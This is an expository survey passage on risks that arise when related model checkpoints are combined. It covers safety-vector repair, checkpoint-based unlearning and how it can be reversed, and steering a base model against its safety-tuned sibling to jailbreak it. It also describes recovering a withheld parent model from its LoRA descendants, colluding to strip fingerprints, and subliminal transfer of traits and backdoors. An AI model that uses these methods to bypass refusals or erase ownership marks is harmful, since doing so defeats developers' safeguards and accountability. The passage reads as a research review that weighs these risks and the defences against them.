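On a Qwen2.5 model, adding the whole difference worked about as well as adding the filtered version, so the simple approach is not always bad. Neither column shows whether the repaired models also started refusing harmless requests.

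*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse failure, in which adding a plain safety difference to a medical model raised its unsafe answers from 8% to 23%. The same approach reduced unsafe answers from 80% to 2% in a coding model and from 47% to 4% in a maths model. The paper's own method extracts the safety difference in a way meant to separate it from other skills, then adjusts its strength in different parts of the model. This method reduced the medical model's unsafe answers to 0.2%, but it still needs a safe model with the same architecture as the one being repaired.

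The explanation may be that no single correction suits every model. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of LoRA corrections for fields such as medicine and law. The two in each pair differed only in whether their training data included safety examples. Harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time without these examples and 1.4% of the time with them. But the directions of the changes needed to make a medical model and a legal model safe were almost unrelated.

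Arazzi and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the right change for each new correction from that correction's weights. This cut the success rate of harmful prompts from about 70% to 13%, and the models kept about 88% of their specialised knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 corrections from a public hosting site. However, the network has to be retrained for every base model.

This result seems to conflict with LSSF, which assumes that safety occupies a set of directions that fine-tuning leaves in place. The different starting models may explain the conflict. LSSF repairs chat models that used to refuse harmful requests, and restoring refusal may be easier than creating it in base models that never refused, which Arazzi and colleagues worked with. *SafeGene* (2026) falls between the two, with a safety correction that can be reused within one model family but needs light recalibration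 for each task.

A safety direction taken from one model can sometimes improve the safety of a sibling of a different size too. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) extracts this direction from a model's activations rather than by subtracting checkpoints. It reports that the direction from a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights improved the safety of the 14-billion version more than the smaller model's own direction did. The swap was possible because the two models' activations have the same width. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that separately trained models arrange their units at random, and the paper leaves the explanation open.

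Anyone could also subtract a published safety difference to make a model less safe. Since removing refusals from a single open model is already easy, this probably adds little to what an attacker can do.

### Unlearning with an earlier checkpoint

Subtraction can also remove the influence of particular documents. The obvious method is to fine-tune the finished model on the unwanted documents again, then subtract the resulting difference. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, suspected that this gives a poor estimate because the model already knows the documents. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, starts from an earlier checkpoint C that has not yet seen them. Fine-tuning C on the documents produces a difference v, and the unlearned model is

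θ_unlearned = θ_original − αv,

where α sets the strength. An optional extra term, calculated in the same way from data the model should keep, helps to protect the rest of its knowledge.

In one test, the researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model on false information about well-known subjects. Its accuracy on questions about those subjects was 44.3%, compared with 64.8% for a model that had not seen the falsehoods. Subtracting a difference calculated from the finished model raised accuracy only to 44.5%, while Model State Arithmetic raised it to 64.0%.

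The earlier checkpoint does not have to be recent. In the same test with OLMo 2, a checkpoint from immediately before training on the false documents restored accuracy from 37.6% to 47.8%, while one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier restored it to 45.7%. The target was 49.8%. Distance mattered more when the model had to forget some invented authors and retain others. With the nearest checkpoint, the model answered 82% of questions about the remaining authors acceptably, compared with 64% with the most distant one. Even with the nearest, its answers about the forgotten authors matched those of a model never trained on them only 42% of the time.

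Unlearning can also go wrong by making the deleted data too unfamiliar to the model, as a test with books shows. Rezaei and colleagues measured how well a membership inference attack could recognise the deleted books, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The attack scored 1.00 on the original model, 0.45 on a model that had never seen the books, and 0.04 after unlearning with one of the more distant checkpoints. That last score is so far below chance that an attacker could identify the deleted books by reversing the test.

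Model State Arithmetic also creates a joint risk. If a developer publishes both the original and the unlearned model, anyone can subtract the second from the first to get αv, the scaled weight change from training only on the deleted documents. If checkpoint C is also public, as is common in fully open projects, they can add this difference to C. With the right α, the result is the model that the developer fine-tuned on the deleted documents, which may well recite parts of them. The optional extra term would make this reconstruction less exact, but might not hide the deleted text.

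This follows from the formula, but the paper's benchmarks would not reveal it because they cover only the unlearned model. Rezaei and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer who deletes the data before releasing anything. That use is much safer because outsiders never get the original model. The method is risky when used to correct a model whose weights are already public.

### Steering against a safety-trained model

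Models can also be combined while they run, through their output probabilities. Their weights need not have the same shape, but the models must share a token vocabulary.

Suppose someone has a base model and a version of it with safety training. For any answer y to a request x, they can calculate

score(y) = log p_safe(y | x) − log p_base(y | x).

The score is positive if safety training made the answer more likely. If a refusal rose from a probability of 0.1 to 0.6, its score is log 6, or about 1.8. If a harmful answer fell from 0.3 to 0.05, its score is about −1.8. Anyone with both checkpoints can therefore recover a usable version of the developer's judgement about which answers are safe, even if the developer never published it. They can use it to steer a model towards high-scoring answers or, if they are malicious, towards low-scoring ones.

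In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the malicious version. At each token, their method shifts the base model's probabilities away from what safety training encouraged. They show mathematically that this approximates the result of training the base model to produce low-scoring answers, but requires no training.

They tried it on four model families with three collections of requests, each divided into harmful and harmless ones, and used two automatic classifiers to judge the answers. This makes 48 comparisons, and the method produced the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of them. The table shows the averages over both kinds of request:

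| Family | Safety-trained model alone | Base model alone | Base contrasted with itself | Base and safety-trained pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

In the first two columns, the researchers instructed the model to behave maliciously. In the third, they compared the base model's probabilities under a malicious instruction with its probabilities under a harmless one. This is the most useful baseline because the attack needs only one checkpoint. For Llama 2, the full method raised the harmful rate by 15.7 points over the instructed base model, but 6.7 of those points came from contrasting the two instructions, and the pair of checkpoints added the other 9.0. Across the four families, the pair added between 5.6 and 10.1 points,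 which is a real increase but considerably smaller than the paper's headline claim of doubling the harm.

Even this gain does not require two closely related models. Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could pair models across families. At a fixed steering strength, the Llama 2 base model produced harmful answers 42.2% of the time when paired with its own chat version and 41.3% when paired with the safety-trained model from the Llama 1 family. The Llama 1 base model produced them slightly more often with Llama 2's chat model than with the safety-trained model from its own family. Withholding one chat model would therefore have achieved little once a compatible one was public. Under the earlier definition, the joint risk nearly disappears after accounting for what is already public.

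Zhou and colleagues also trained a series of models with increasingly strong safety training. Up to a point, steering against a model produced more harmful answers as its safety training got stronger, which supports their warning that safety training can backfire. With the strongest safety training, the steered models tended to give brief answers with limited potential for harm. Over much of the range, steering produced more harmful answers than training a model directly to be harmful, but that comparison used small-scale models made for the purpose. The main experiments did not include the low-compute fine-tuning that removes refusals from a real chat model, so they don't show whether an attacker willing to do some training would gain anything from the pair of checkpoints.

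### Steering a large model with small relatives

The score from a small pair can also steer a larger model. According to Zhou and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues first did this in 2023 for a benign purpose, using the small Llama 2 base and chat models to make a larger base model behave like a chat model. Zhao and colleagues later used a small safe model and a small unsafe one to steer a large safety-trained model towards answers it would normally refuse. They had to fine-tune the small unsafe model themselves, but didn't need to train the large one.

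*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) offers an explanation of why this works. It treats a safety-trained model as a skilled forecaster who has been told to shade her predictions. For example, her employer might want her to understate the chance of rain, so she announces 50%. An ordinary forecaster with no such orders says 40%, and a similar one with the same orders says 20%. The two ordinary forecasters know less about the weather, but the gap between them shows how much the orders lower a forecast. Adding those 20 points to the skilled forecaster's 50% gives 70%, an estimate of what she would have said without the orders.

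Earlier methods multiplied probabilities instead of adding them, which gives about 73% in this example. Multiplication can greatly amplify noise when probabilities are tiny, whereas addition can respond too weakly to a real difference. Lu and colleagues combine the two and prove that, under idealised assumptions, this kind of correction brings the large model closer on average to how it would have answered without safety training. The main assumptions are that the small unsafe model gives unbiased estimates of those answers, and that the small safe model correctly predicts the effect of the large model's training. Neither assumption is exactly true of real models, but the guarantee weakens gradually as the assumptions become less accurate.

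The tests used Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b. The combined rule got past refusals more often than earlier methods, with the clearest improvement on gpt-oss-120b, whose safety training was harder to overcome. It also barely reduced accuracy on maths problems. This matters because many ways of defeating refusals make a model less competent, so its answers to dangerous questions may be useless.

This is better evidence about capability than the emulated disalignment experiments provide. The classifiers in those experiments flag harmful language and inappropriate answers, but they do not check whether instructions would work. Some of the increase in flagged answers also came from ordinary requests. On one set of harmless questions, one classifier flagged 22.7% of the steered Llama 2 answers, up from 8.0% for the base model. Giving offensive answers to harmless questions does not make a model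 useful to someone planning an attack. The experiments show that steered models produce harmful text more often, but they provide very little evidence about whether that text would help anyone.

The maths results show that a large model can keep its skills while a small pair steers it, but not that it gains new ones. The small models push the large model towards answering, and any expertise in the answer has to come mostly from the large model. Since fine-tuning can already remove gpt-oss-120b's refusals, a small pair mainly helps an attacker who cannot afford to train such a large model.

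An attacker can't fine-tune away a closed model's refusals without access to its weights, so a published pair of small checkpoints could matter more. But these methods need probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which commercial interfaces rarely return. Zhou and colleagues left open whether probabilities for the five most likely tokens would be enough.

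## Reconstructing an unreleased parent from its descendants

Someone who has a parent's weights can subtract them from a fine-tuned version's weights to isolate what the training changed. But a developer worried about misuse may keep the base model private and publish only fine-tuned versions, perhaps for chat, programming and medicine. If the developer made each version by adding a LoRA correction to the base weights, someone with several versions may be able to compute the base model almost exactly. This is the clearest known case of joint risk, because no single version would be enough.

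### Why a third version matters

The attack works because LoRA corrections have a low rank, which means that they change a matrix along only a few independent directions. A small example shows how this helps. Take a matrix that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. If the other entries stay at zero, a correction of rank one can change only one of the diagonal numbers:

| Model | Diagonal |
|---|---|
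| Private parent | 4, 7, 2 |
| Version 1 | 5, 7, 2 |
| Version 2 | 4, 8, 2 |
| Version 3 | 4, 7, 3 |

Someone with the first two versions can see that they differ in the first two numbers, but can't tell which version has the original value of each. The parent could be (4, 7, 2), with each correction adding one, or (5, 8, 2), with each correction subtracting one. Version 3 rules out the second possibility, because getting from (5, 8, 2) to (4, 7, 3) takes three changes and a rank-one correction allows only one.

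The same reasoning applies to full matrices. Call the parent W and the first two rank-one corrections M₁ and M₂. The published matrices, W + M₁ and W + M₂, fit equally well with a false parent, W + M₁ + M₂, because they differ from it by only M₂ and M₁ respectively. A third version, W + M₃, differs from the false parent by M₃ − M₁ − M₂, which generally has rank three. Three versions rule out every false parent if the corrections point in independent directions. The same holds for corrections of rank r as long as 3r is no larger than the width of the matrix.

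The condition about independent directions means that anything all the versions share looks like part of the parent. If a developer safety-trains the base model and then makes every variant from the result, comparing the variants leads back to the safety-trained model, not the base model.

### How Spectral DeTuning works

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, introduced a method for this called Spectral DeTuning. For each matrix, it looks for one shared W and a separate low-rank Mᵢ for each published version W′ᵢ that together minimise

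Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank r or less.

Finding W and the corrections at the same time is difficult, but finding either is easy once the other is known, so the method alternates between them. It starts with the average of all the versions as a guess for W. It subtracts this guess from each version and keeps the r strongest directions of the difference as that version's correction. It then subtracts each correction from its version and averages the results, which gives a better guess for W.

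In the example, the first average is (4.33, 7.33, 2.33). Version 1 differs from it by (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), so the method takes 0.67 as the correction and ignores the other two differences. Subtracting it from version 1 leaves (4.33, 7, 2). Doing the same for the other two versions brings the average to (4.11, 7.11, 2.11). Each round cuts the error to a third.

The method needs no training data and never runs the model. Horwitz and colleagues report that a cluster of desktop graphics processors could recover a seven-billion-weight Mistral model in under five minutes. An attacker doesn't need to know the corrections' ranks in advance. The difference between two versions has a rank no higher than the sum of their corrections' ranks, so an attacker can narrow down the individual ranks by comparing many pairs. This gave the correct ranks in all the hundreds of combinations the researchers tried.

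### What the experiments recovered

The researchers tested a vision transformer (ViT) that classifies images, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. All three parents were already public, so they could check their reconstructions against the originals. They trained the ViT and Mistral descendants themselves and downloaded the Stable Diffusion descendants from Civitai, a site where people share image models.

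Each matrix's error score is the base-10 logarithm of its mean squared error, and the overall score is the average across matrices. A score of −16 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00000001 per weight.

| Parent | Versions used | One version, unchanged | Average of the versions | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
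| Mistral, trained on conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral, then trained on preferred answers | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The column for one unchanged version is a reasonable single-checkpoint baseline, because a single version reveals little about which directions its correction changed.

The recovered models also behaved like their parents. Images from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 on a scale of visual difference from the originals, while images from a fine-tuned version scored 0.514. In the examples shown for the second Mistral test, the recovered model answered questions about pearls and cats in the same words as the parent. Results for the first Mistral test varied much more between runs.

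In the second Mistral test, the recovered model behaved like its parent only when the researchers used eight versions, although three should be enough in principle. This may be because they trained the versions on overlapping samples of the same data, so the corrections may have pointed in similar directions.

The method also worked less well at higher ranks. With ViT corrections of rank 8, the error score was −15.6. At rank 32 it was −4.8, about the same as with no recovery attempt. A second set of runs reached −9.6 at rank 32, but the paper labels both sets as using five versions, which is probably a mistake. The ViT's matrices are 768 wide, easily enough for three independent corrections of rank 32, so the versions probably contained the information needed to recover the parent, and a better search might find it. Horwitz and colleagues expect future methods to need fewer versions.

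### Who would be exposed

The attack depends on low-rank corrections. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction, so no limit on rank rules out false parents. Horwitz and colleagues describe this as probably the hardest case and leave it unsolved.

The researchers also knew of no foundation-model family released in the vulnerable form. Some developers published several versions of a model, and some used LoRA for safety training, but none were known to do both. The Stable Diffusion test used real files from the internet, but it revealed nothing secret because the parent was public.

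Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and none seems to have been published since. They hoped that training could be changed so that recovery would require an impractical number of versions. The algebra suggests two simpler precautions, which still need testing. A developer could finish safety training before making any variants, or make the variants with full fine-tuning.

The harm from this attack depends on why the developer withheld the parent. If the developer withheld it only because it was not trained to refuse requests, recovering it may give an attacker little, since they can already remove refusals from a single open model with little effort. The attack matters more if the exact weights are valuable or if the parent would help with another attack.

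One such attack estimates how much data went into a fine-tuned version. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, found that Stable Diffusion corrections trained on fewer images tend to be larger, which they attribute to overfitting. Their method identified the exact number of training images 69% of the time when there were one to six, and 92% of the time when the choices were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. The attacker must first train practice models from the same parent, so withholding the parent would normally prevent the attack. Spectral DeTuning could supply both the parent and the separate corrections, though Salama and colleagues worked with corrections they already had.

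### Inferring shared ancestry

An attacker first has to know which models share a parent. For LoRA versions, the attacker can tell by subtracting one model's weights from another's. Horwitz and colleagues added a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set of descendants of version 1.5. The differences among the 1.5 descendants had low rank, but the difference between the 1.4 descendant and each of the others had full rank, so it was easy to find and remove.

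This test does not work for fully fine-tuned models, because their differences can have full rank even when they share a parent. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) use a cruder feature of the weights. They measure the size of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and record how it changes from the first layer to the last. Two models with closely matching profiles are probably related. If one model has more layers, the researchers stretch the shorter profile to fit.

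Across more than 110 pairs of open models, the profiles matched best for models from the same base and worst for models with separate origins. Models of different sizes from the same series fell in between. Earlier methods could usually recognise a shared base but had trouble telling a same-series pair from an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues also compare the main directions in the weights. This comparison can distinguish descendants of one base by how much data they trained on and the kind of training.

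Renaming a model or shuffling the units in each layer would not hide its origin from a test like this, because neither changes the size of any matrix. Rescaling the weights might hide it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) reports a different test that still works after fine-tuning, merging, shuffling and deliberate attempts to evade it. The main purpose of this research is to help developers prove that someone has copied their model.

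### Erasing the marks on individual copies

Ancestry tests cannot show which customer leaked a model, because every customer's copy has the same ancestry. A developer can instead put a different hidden mark in each copy. Anyone who holds several copies then faces the reverse of the earlier problem, because the copies share the same model and differ in their marks.

Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied this problem for files such as software and music. Customers who compare their copies can find the places where they differ, and altering those places can disguise who leaked the file. But they cannot detect the parts of the identifying marks that all their copies share. A developer can therefore design the marks so that any small group shares enough of them to identify at least one member. Such marks have to be long. According to Peikert, shelat and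 Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, the length of Boneh and Shaw's marks grows with the cube of the number of colluders, so planning for twice as many colluders makes them eight times as long.

With neural networks, colluders can average their models' weights instead of searching for differences. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, tested this on image generators whose pictures contain a hidden string of bits identifying the customer. Averaging two copies did not noticeably affect image quality, but with most marking methods the hidden string then matched each customer's mark at only about 75% of positions, below the roughly 85% that the paper's own detector normally requires. Two random marks agree at about half their positions, and averaging should preserve those bits. At the remaining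 positions, the merged model's bit can match only one customer's mark, so it matches each about half the time, which gives 50% plus half of 50%, or 75%.

Fei and colleagues propose a defence that ruins the model produced by averaging copies. In a method resembling weight teleportation, they shuffle, rescale and flip the signs of certain weights in each customer's copy, so that the copies work normally but no longer line up. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the average of two copies scored 80 with this defence and 24 without it. The match to each mark was still only about 75%, so the defence protects the developer by making the merged model useless rather than by preserving the marks. As with teleportation, realigning the weights might defeat it.

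The same kind of disguise might also block Spectral DeTuning, which needs the models' weights to line up. If a developer added marks as low-rank corrections, holders of three or more copies could perhaps compute the unmarked model. This would remove the marks more thoroughly than averaging, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Classifiers raise another difficulty because their marks are often unusual answers to special test inputs. Codes against collusion typically rely on a marking assumption, which here means that the colluders' model will give an answer assigned to at least one of them. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) point out that a merged network may instead give an answer that neither original would have given, which is not evidence against anyone. They train the marks to withstand merging, and note that one dishonest participant could pose as two to obtain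 a second copy.

### Collusion against language-model fingerprints

Marks in language models usually work in a similar way. The developer trains each copy to give unusual answers to certain secret questions, then asks those questions to any service suspected of running a leaked copy. These question-answer pairs are called fingerprints.

Suppose three companies have copies of a model, each with different fingerprints, and they pool their copies. They can send every question to all three copies and return the majority answer. Only one copy gives any particular secret answer, so the majority vote removes it. The companies can also refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree.

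Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, counter this by giving each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies. Some fingerprints will then be in all three colluders' copies, so those copies will agree on the secret answer. In a test with 2,048 copies, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint. With about 2,048 fingerprints in total, or 500 per copy, the researchers almost always identified at least one of three colluders.

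By a rough calculation, all three copies share about 29 of the 2,048 fingerprints, since the chance that all three have a particular one is 0.243³, or about 1.4%. These 29 still appear even if the colluders refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree. Each colluder's copy has all 29, while an innocent customer's copy would have about seven.

The defence gets harder as the group of colluders grows. Nasery and colleagues prove that a certain number of fingerprints is always enough, assuming the colluders give the answer whenever all their copies agree on one, but that number rises about 25-fold from three colluders to four. They doubt that large groups are practical, because running several models for every question multiplies the compute needed. This applies to voting, but not to averaging the weights into a single model. They leave colluders who also fine-tune their models to future work.

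Sometimes an attacker can defeat a fingerprint without a second copy of the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested MergePrint, a fingerprint designed to survive merging. Its secret questions look unnatural, and a small language model that filtered out strange text blocked all of them without making the service less useful. A second copy therefore adds no risk for fingerprints like these. Nasery and colleagues use natural-sounding questions partly to avoid such filters.

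The second model doesn't have to be a copy of the first either. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined groups of three fingerprinted models, most of which came from different developers. One method favours words to which at least two of the models assign high probability, which removes a secret answer that only one has learned. In the main test it suppressed every fingerprint, and the combined system performed at least as well on ordinary tasks as its best member. A second method, which uses the models to select the most natural of their complete answers, suppressed an average of 78% to 100% of fingerprints, depending on the type.

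In the same study, an existing method that retrains a single model removed 90% to 100% of the fingerprints, so combining models added little. But that method needs different settings for each type of fingerprint, and these are hard to choose without knowing the type. Fu and colleagues also picked strong helper models, which makes it easier for the combined system to perform well. A thief with a model far better than anything public might find no suitable helper except another copy of the same model, which would make a second copy much more valuable.

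## Distillation between related models

Anyone who can query a model can train another model, the student, on its answers, even if the original runs only on its developer's servers and outsiders cannot subtract or average its weights. Usually the student learns only what the answers show. But if both models come from the same starting model, the student can also acquire traits with no visible connection to the answers. When a developer publishes a base model and sells access to a restricted model built on it, everyone who downloads the base gets a close relative of the restricted model to use as a student.

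### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only responses containing nothing but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it had never seen the instruction. The preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

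The fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 has since closed, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work on open models. In one experiment, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a control student. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, since in a test of animal preferences a simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance.

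But the effect was smaller in Gemma and nearly absent in Ministral. When the intended animal was an elephant, dog or tiger, the training made Qwen less likely to name it.

### Why the starting weights matter

In a toy example, a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. The numbers it writes depend on a, and its preference for cats is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves its weights to (1, 1), which raises its preference to 2 and, as a side effect, shifts its numbers by 1. A student that starts at (0, 0) and learns only to match those numbers moves to (1, 0). Its preference for cats rises to 1, half the teacher's, although its training data contained nothing about cats. In an unrelated model, the numbers might depend on weights that don't affect its preference for cats.

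The argument by Cloud and colleagues generalises this. Suppose training the trait into the teacher changed the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the unrelated data changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. A small training step that narrows this gap changes the student's weights by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the step size. In this simplified version,

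Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect at all on the unrelated outputs. The argument requires the same J for both models, so they must have the same starting weights. It also covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that a student model can acquire an ability from its teacher over many training steps even when its updates align only very slightly with the direction that improves that ability. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only those three outputs, using only images of random noise. The student recognised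 55% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Its updates were nearly at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before.

### How close the relationship must be

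"The same starting model" could mean the same pretrained checkpoint or just the same random weights before pretraining. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these using small open models whose training histories are known. They trained many students on number sequences and counted the runs in which the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did:

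| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo checkpoint | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same random start, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different random start and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
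| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is possible but usually weak. Sharing only the random initial weights increased transfer somewhat in Pythia and not at all in OLMo. A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart probably differ too much for number sequences to transfer much between them, even if both started from the same weights.

Whether the teacher and student were related mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's output probabilities rather than its text. In these tests, the student wrote ordinary prose and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. A fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, probably because the probabilities included the one for "bear". Students built from the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. When Tang and colleagues excluded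 animal names from a version of this training, transfer dropped sharply. Some remained between copies of the same model, but almost none passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

Ordinary prose can also pass a preference to a student model unrelated to its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and Ronald Reagan between model families. A shared ancestor seems to matter most when the training data has no meaning that an unrelated model could learn from.

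Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out, compared with about 9% for untrained Qwen. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so it is not only a LoRA artifact. Still, its sensitivity to instructions is a reason to expect that it will sometimes fail outside the laboratory.

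### From preferences to abilities

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether abilities can transfer as well as harmless traits such as a preference for owls. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in strings of words, collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, and filtered out anything about counting or spelling. Training the original Qwen model on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's own answers scored 26.6%. When training changed only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%. The teachers scored above 95%.

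The researchers also trained an unrelated model, Nemotron, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. This looks like strong evidence that the models must be related, but the test had eleven equally common answers, so guessing gives about 9%. Nemotron could not do the task to begin with, whereas Qwen already had some ability for the training to strengthen. The failure might reflect that difference as well as the different ancestry. (Nemotron did reach 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.)

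Transferring a new ability was harder, even between copies of one model. In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. After training on about 260,000 unrelated responses, the student accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The ability transferred only when the student saw the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. A student that saw only the text learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average.

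Backdoors can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained student models on number sequences it generated. Students trained on the model's output probabilities replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to prompts with a man's name or no name. A student trained on the text alone reached 17% at best and needed 50 times as much data. Someone who distils a restricted model could therefore give their own model hidden behaviour they did not want.

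### What an outsider would need

These experiments suggest a way around a restricted model's safeguards. Suppose a developer publishes a base model, trains it further on hazardous chemistry, and offers the result through an interface that blocks chemistry questions. An outsider could ask the restricted model for poems and number sequences instead, then train the published base on them in the hope that it acquires some of the chemistry knowledge. This would probably work less well with an unrelated base model, so publishing the base could create a joint risk with the restricted model.

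None of the studies described here transferred hazardous knowledge, and there are several reasons to doubt that such a transfer would work well. The experiments on abilities each tested one narrow skill, and the teachers differed from their students by a short round of training. A commercial model may differ from its published base in thousands of ways, and its answers on unrelated topics would reflect all of them. The argument from shared weights also becomes less reliable as the two models' weights diverge.

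The data would also be hard to get. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes the large requirement to random noise in the sampled outputs. Training on fresh outputs averages this noise out, but training repeatedly on the same outputs does not. Output probabilities would help, but most interfaces return few or none. Letter counting is the worrying exception, because 11,000 text answers were enough.

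The outsider might also have easier options than subliminal learning. If the interface answers useful questions about the subject, ordinary distillation works on any capable student, as in the chemistry experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues. An outsider who already has suitable training documents can teach the base model directly. Subliminal learning would help most when the teacher's training data is scarce and the teacher's safeguards block everything close to the subject.

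Rewording the outputs might interfere with the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing a teacher's responses or shuffling its numbers destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia and 5% to 36% survived in OLMo.

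In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a way to suppress a trait that a student model picks up from its teacher, without knowing beforehand what the trait is. They train on several datasets from one teacher and look for the weight change that recurs, since the trait stays the same while the tasks vary. This helps someone who trains a student in good faith, but the same method can amplify the trait, so it does not protect a developer from an outsider who wants it.

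### Relearning from a relative that kept the knowledge

When the student is an unlearned model and the teacher is the original, which still has the removed ability, the simplest attack is to ask the original about the subject and train the unlearned model on its answers. Any teacher that knows the subject would work, and a textbook might too. The student relearns quickly because approximate unlearning leaves much of the ability in its weights, so the speed of relearning is weak evidence about the teacher.

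A shared ancestor could help the student recover unlearned knowledge if the original model refuses to discuss the subject. The two models differ mainly by the unlearning edit, so training the student to match the original on unrelated text should move its weights partly back towards their old values. The letter-counting result makes this plausible, because a suppressed ability is more like a weak one than an absent one, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test an unlearned student.

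*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that an unlearned model tends to recover forgotten material after fine-tuning on harmless data, even without a teacher model. If the original model's weights are public, an attacker can use that model instead. Relearning from a related model is therefore a separate concern only if the original's weights are kept behind an interface and the unlearned model resists ordinary fine-tuning.

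### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation can also make unlearning harder to undo. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing why changing a model's outputs is not enough for unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the oracle in the same way.

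When the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the fresh model and the oracle, which learned it at about the same speed. All three had behaved alike beforehand, so tests of their answers could not have revealed which one still had traces of Korean in its weights.

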